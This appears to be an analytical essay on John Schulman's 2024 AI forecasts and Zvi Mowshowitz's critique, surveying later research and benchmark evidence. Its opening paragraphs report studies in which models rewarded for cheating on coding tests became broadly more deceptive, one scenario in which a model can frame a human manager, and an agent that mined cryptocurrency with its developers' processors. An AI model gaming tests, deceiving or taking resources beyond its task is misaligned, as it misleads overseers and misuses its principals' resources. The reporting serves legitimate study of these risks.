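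Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct answers failed, and told the model about ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up doing so nearly every time. They then tested the models in simulated situations unrelated to coding. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

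The result reveals a worrying side to Schulman's story of the 30 examples. A little training can teach a model a general lesson, but not always one its developers chose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers similarly found that a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on coding tests became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so. They also traced this kind of spreading misbehaviour to features inside models that correspond to bad personas. If Schulman is right that post-training selects a character, rewarding a model for cheating may select a dishonest character.

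Developers can partly control this. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models still cheated, but they behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. They then tried to teach the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The resulting model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Individual runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Post-training can evidently change what a model says about a subject without changing how it will respond to later training.

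Other researchers have found weaker effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models from two families. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs. Jose and Stastny used one model and made honest success impossible, so their study shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often ordinary training has that effect.

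None of these studies found a model seizing power to finish a coding task. Jose and Stastny and the UK team both used the closest test, in which the model plays an assistant at a trading firm. The firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can frame one. A model that does so gains influence dishonestly. But the scenario makes the reward for framing someone obvious, and a model might do it because training has made it generally dishonest, not because it plans to use the influence for something else.

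A case from a real training run comes closer to what Schulman found hard to imagine. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, an AI agent called ROME used some of its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. No instruction had mentioned mining, and the agent's tasks did not require it. The developers called this an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools. ROME clearly took resources outside the scope of its task. Instrumental convergence would predict that an AI does this because the resources help it with its work, but the paper gives no evidence that the mining helped ROME in this way.

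## Schulman's forecasts and what Zvi thought they implied

The faster AI improves, the sooner Schulman's methods would have to control much more capable systems. He gave Patel four answers relevant to this.

| Subject | Schulman's words | Date, counting from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models carrying out whole coding projects | "Even in one or two years" | May 2025 to May 2026 |
| Whether to plan for AGI "very soon" | "I think that would be reasonable" | None |
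| When AGI might come, if not next year | "It could be two or three years instead" | May 2026 to May 2027 |
| Median date for AI to replace him in his job | "Maybe five years" | May 2029 |

Schulman's answers about coding and his job are forecasts, but he gave the two about AGI as concessions while Patel pressed him on how OpenAI would handle AGI arriving within a year or so. He did not give a probability for "two or three years".

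The episode's full title nevertheless includes the phrase "plan for 2027 AGI", which uses the later end of Schulman's "two or three years". The heading for this exchange is "Plan for AGI 2025", which uses the year from Patel's hypothetical. Some listeners also took the remark as a timeline, including the LessWrong reader who accused OpenAI of lip service.

### Where Schulman expected the gains to come from

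Patel estimated that the models of 2024 could work coherently for about five minutes. Schulman said this was partly because most of their training data covered single steps. He expected labs to train models on whole projects, with reinforcement learning that rewarded either the final result or each step. Since hardly anyone had tried this, he thought there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit".

He also expected models to get better at recovering from their mistakes, which matters more the longer a job is. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. It will finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and a 1,000-step job almost never. If it makes mistakes just as often but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, it will finish the 100-step job about 90% of the time, and it will be as likely to finish a 1,000-step job as it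 was to finish the 100-step job before.

Schulman thought that a stronger model, which generalises well, could learn to get back on track from a handful of examples of someone doing so, some of them already in its pre-training data.

Patel asked whether each jump in task length, from an hour to a week to a month, would take ten times more computing power. Schulman agreed that longer tasks would need smarter models that cost more to train, but he didn't expect a neat scaling law. He said people seem to use the same mental machinery to plan for next month and for the next century, so a model that reaches a certain level might suddenly be able to handle much longer tasks.

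Schulman did not think this alone would produce AGI. Human experts might still have better taste in which ideas to pursue and deal better with ambiguity, and he thought both could matter in research. Models would also have trouble with user interfaces, the physical world and access to the things they needed, but he called these barriers "mundane" and expected most of them to disappear fairly quickly. Another gap was learning on the job. Models learned either in one huge training run or from the text they were given, and he said people "haven't really pushed too hard" on anything in between.

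### A five-year median and a plan for helpful assistants

Zvi thought these views did not fit together. He found much of Schulman's thinking excellent for a world in which AI stays mundane, where models gain new modalities such as images and video, become more helpful through post-training and carry out longer chains of actions "without the AI being that much smarter". But Schulman expected AI to do his job in about five years, so by his own account that world would not last long. Zvi wrote that Schulman "does not seem to appreciate what it would mean" for AI to do that job.

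Because the job was improving AI, a system that could do it could help build its successor, and a lab could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Safeguards designed for a helpful assistant would then have to work on systems improving much faster than before.

Zvi acknowledged that Schulman did not expect progress to level off. Patel had asked about this because no model had clearly surpassed GPT-4 in the year since its release. Schulman replied that new generations take a long time to prepare and train, and that he didn't expect labs to run short of data immediately. But Zvi complained that the practical ideas made sense mainly if progress did plateau.

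Part of the mismatch came from the questions. Patel had asked for Schulman's "modal scenario", the most likely course of events, for the next few years, and Schulman described assistants that people direct at problems of their choosing. Patel asked about Schulman's job last and ended the interview right after he answered, so Schulman never had to reconcile the two answers. They are partly compatible, because a median of five years leaves an even chance that his job lasts longer, and AI might not take it until after "the next few years".

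But Schulman's uncertainty does not answer the charge, because anyone who sees an even chance of losing a job like his to AI by 2029 needs a plan for that case, and great uncertainty around the median also makes a much earlier date more likely. Yet when Patel raised the prospect of AIs running whole firms, Schulman said that this was "looking a ways ahead" and hard to imagine. An AI that could run post-training at OpenAI could probably run many ordinary businesses, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Zvi was right about the disconnect, although a follow-up question might have narrowed it.

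### The weak definition of AGI and the Microsoft contract

Zvi's other explanation was that Schulman and his colleagues were using "a very weak definition of AGI". He wondered in passing whether OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its largest backer, was part of the reason.

Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the companies' deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves plenty of room for argument. OpenAI had a motive to set a low threshold for AGI, because reaching it early would free the company from the licence.

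But in 2023 the two companies had agreed on a different test, which became public only in December 2024. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A model that worked like a competent colleague would not meet that test unless it could also generate that much profit. Zvi could not have known about the test in May 2024, but it makes the contract a poor explanation for a weak definition. A simpler explanation is that Schulman first used the term AGI when answering Patel's question about a model that works like a human colleague, and he seems to have treated AGI and such a model as much the same thing.

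The clause no longer applies. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The following April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with it through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

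### Coding projects by 2026

The coding forecast came true. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, describes how researchers estimate the expert's time for each task, then fit a curve for the model's chance of success at each length. In a simple version, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

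Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. Both models came out within Schulman's two years. Even a horizon of 5.3 hours is enough for a small project with several files and tests, which is about what Schulman had described.

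METR then added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's own write-up, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) caution that this progress is getting harder to measure.

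METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single estimate in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour estimate could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

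Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from passing through this range, but Schulman's forecast depended on the harder range above it, which models have now got well past.

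Work inside the labs is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the labs' internal figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticizing the extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, but such a large gap suggests that a week-long horizon on a benchmark is no guide to how long a model can be left alone with real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

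### Taste, and the forecast for 2029

Schulman said in May 2024 that AGI was possible in "two or three years", which means by May 2027 at the latest. Since he only called it possible, he would not be wrong if AGI had not arrived by then. It has not yet arrived by Patel's standard of a dependable colleague. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

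Those failings look a lot like the lack of taste that Schulman expected, and other tests have had similar results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Prime Intellect, an AI company, cut agents off from the internet so they could not rely on other people's solutions to a research problem. No run produced a fundamentally new method, though the better models chose experiments more wisely and interpreted noisy results more carefully.

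The contrast with coding also fits the mechanism Schulman described. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can automatically check whether code passes its tests faster than anyone can judge whether a research direction was a good choice. Labs could therefore use reinforcement learning to train models for longer coding projects well before they could use it to teach research taste.

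AI already does some of the work that Schulman's team did in 2024. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic describes a smaller human role, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder.

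AI may speed up research considerably before it can replace a lead researcher. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that progress on the company's own capability index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably behind much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence.

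Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He gave METR's broader estimate as about twice the earlier pace (range 1.3 to 3 times) and stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck to further acceleration. He wrote that full RSI might be less than a year away on a "naive extrapolation", and he expected it to go badly if it came that fast. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

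Taste, the ability to choose what to work on, is the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. Benchmarks mostly measure work that someone can check, so an index built from them could climb quickly while models' taste remained poor. But poor taste may not hold research back for long if a lab can try thousands of mediocre ideas and keep the few that work.

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (about 2,000 hours) in about 20 months, reaching that length by the middle of 2028. Patel had asked what models would still lack at that point, and Schulman suggested taste, among other things. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. That is 14 months before Schulman's median date for losing his job, which Patel had called "pretty soon".
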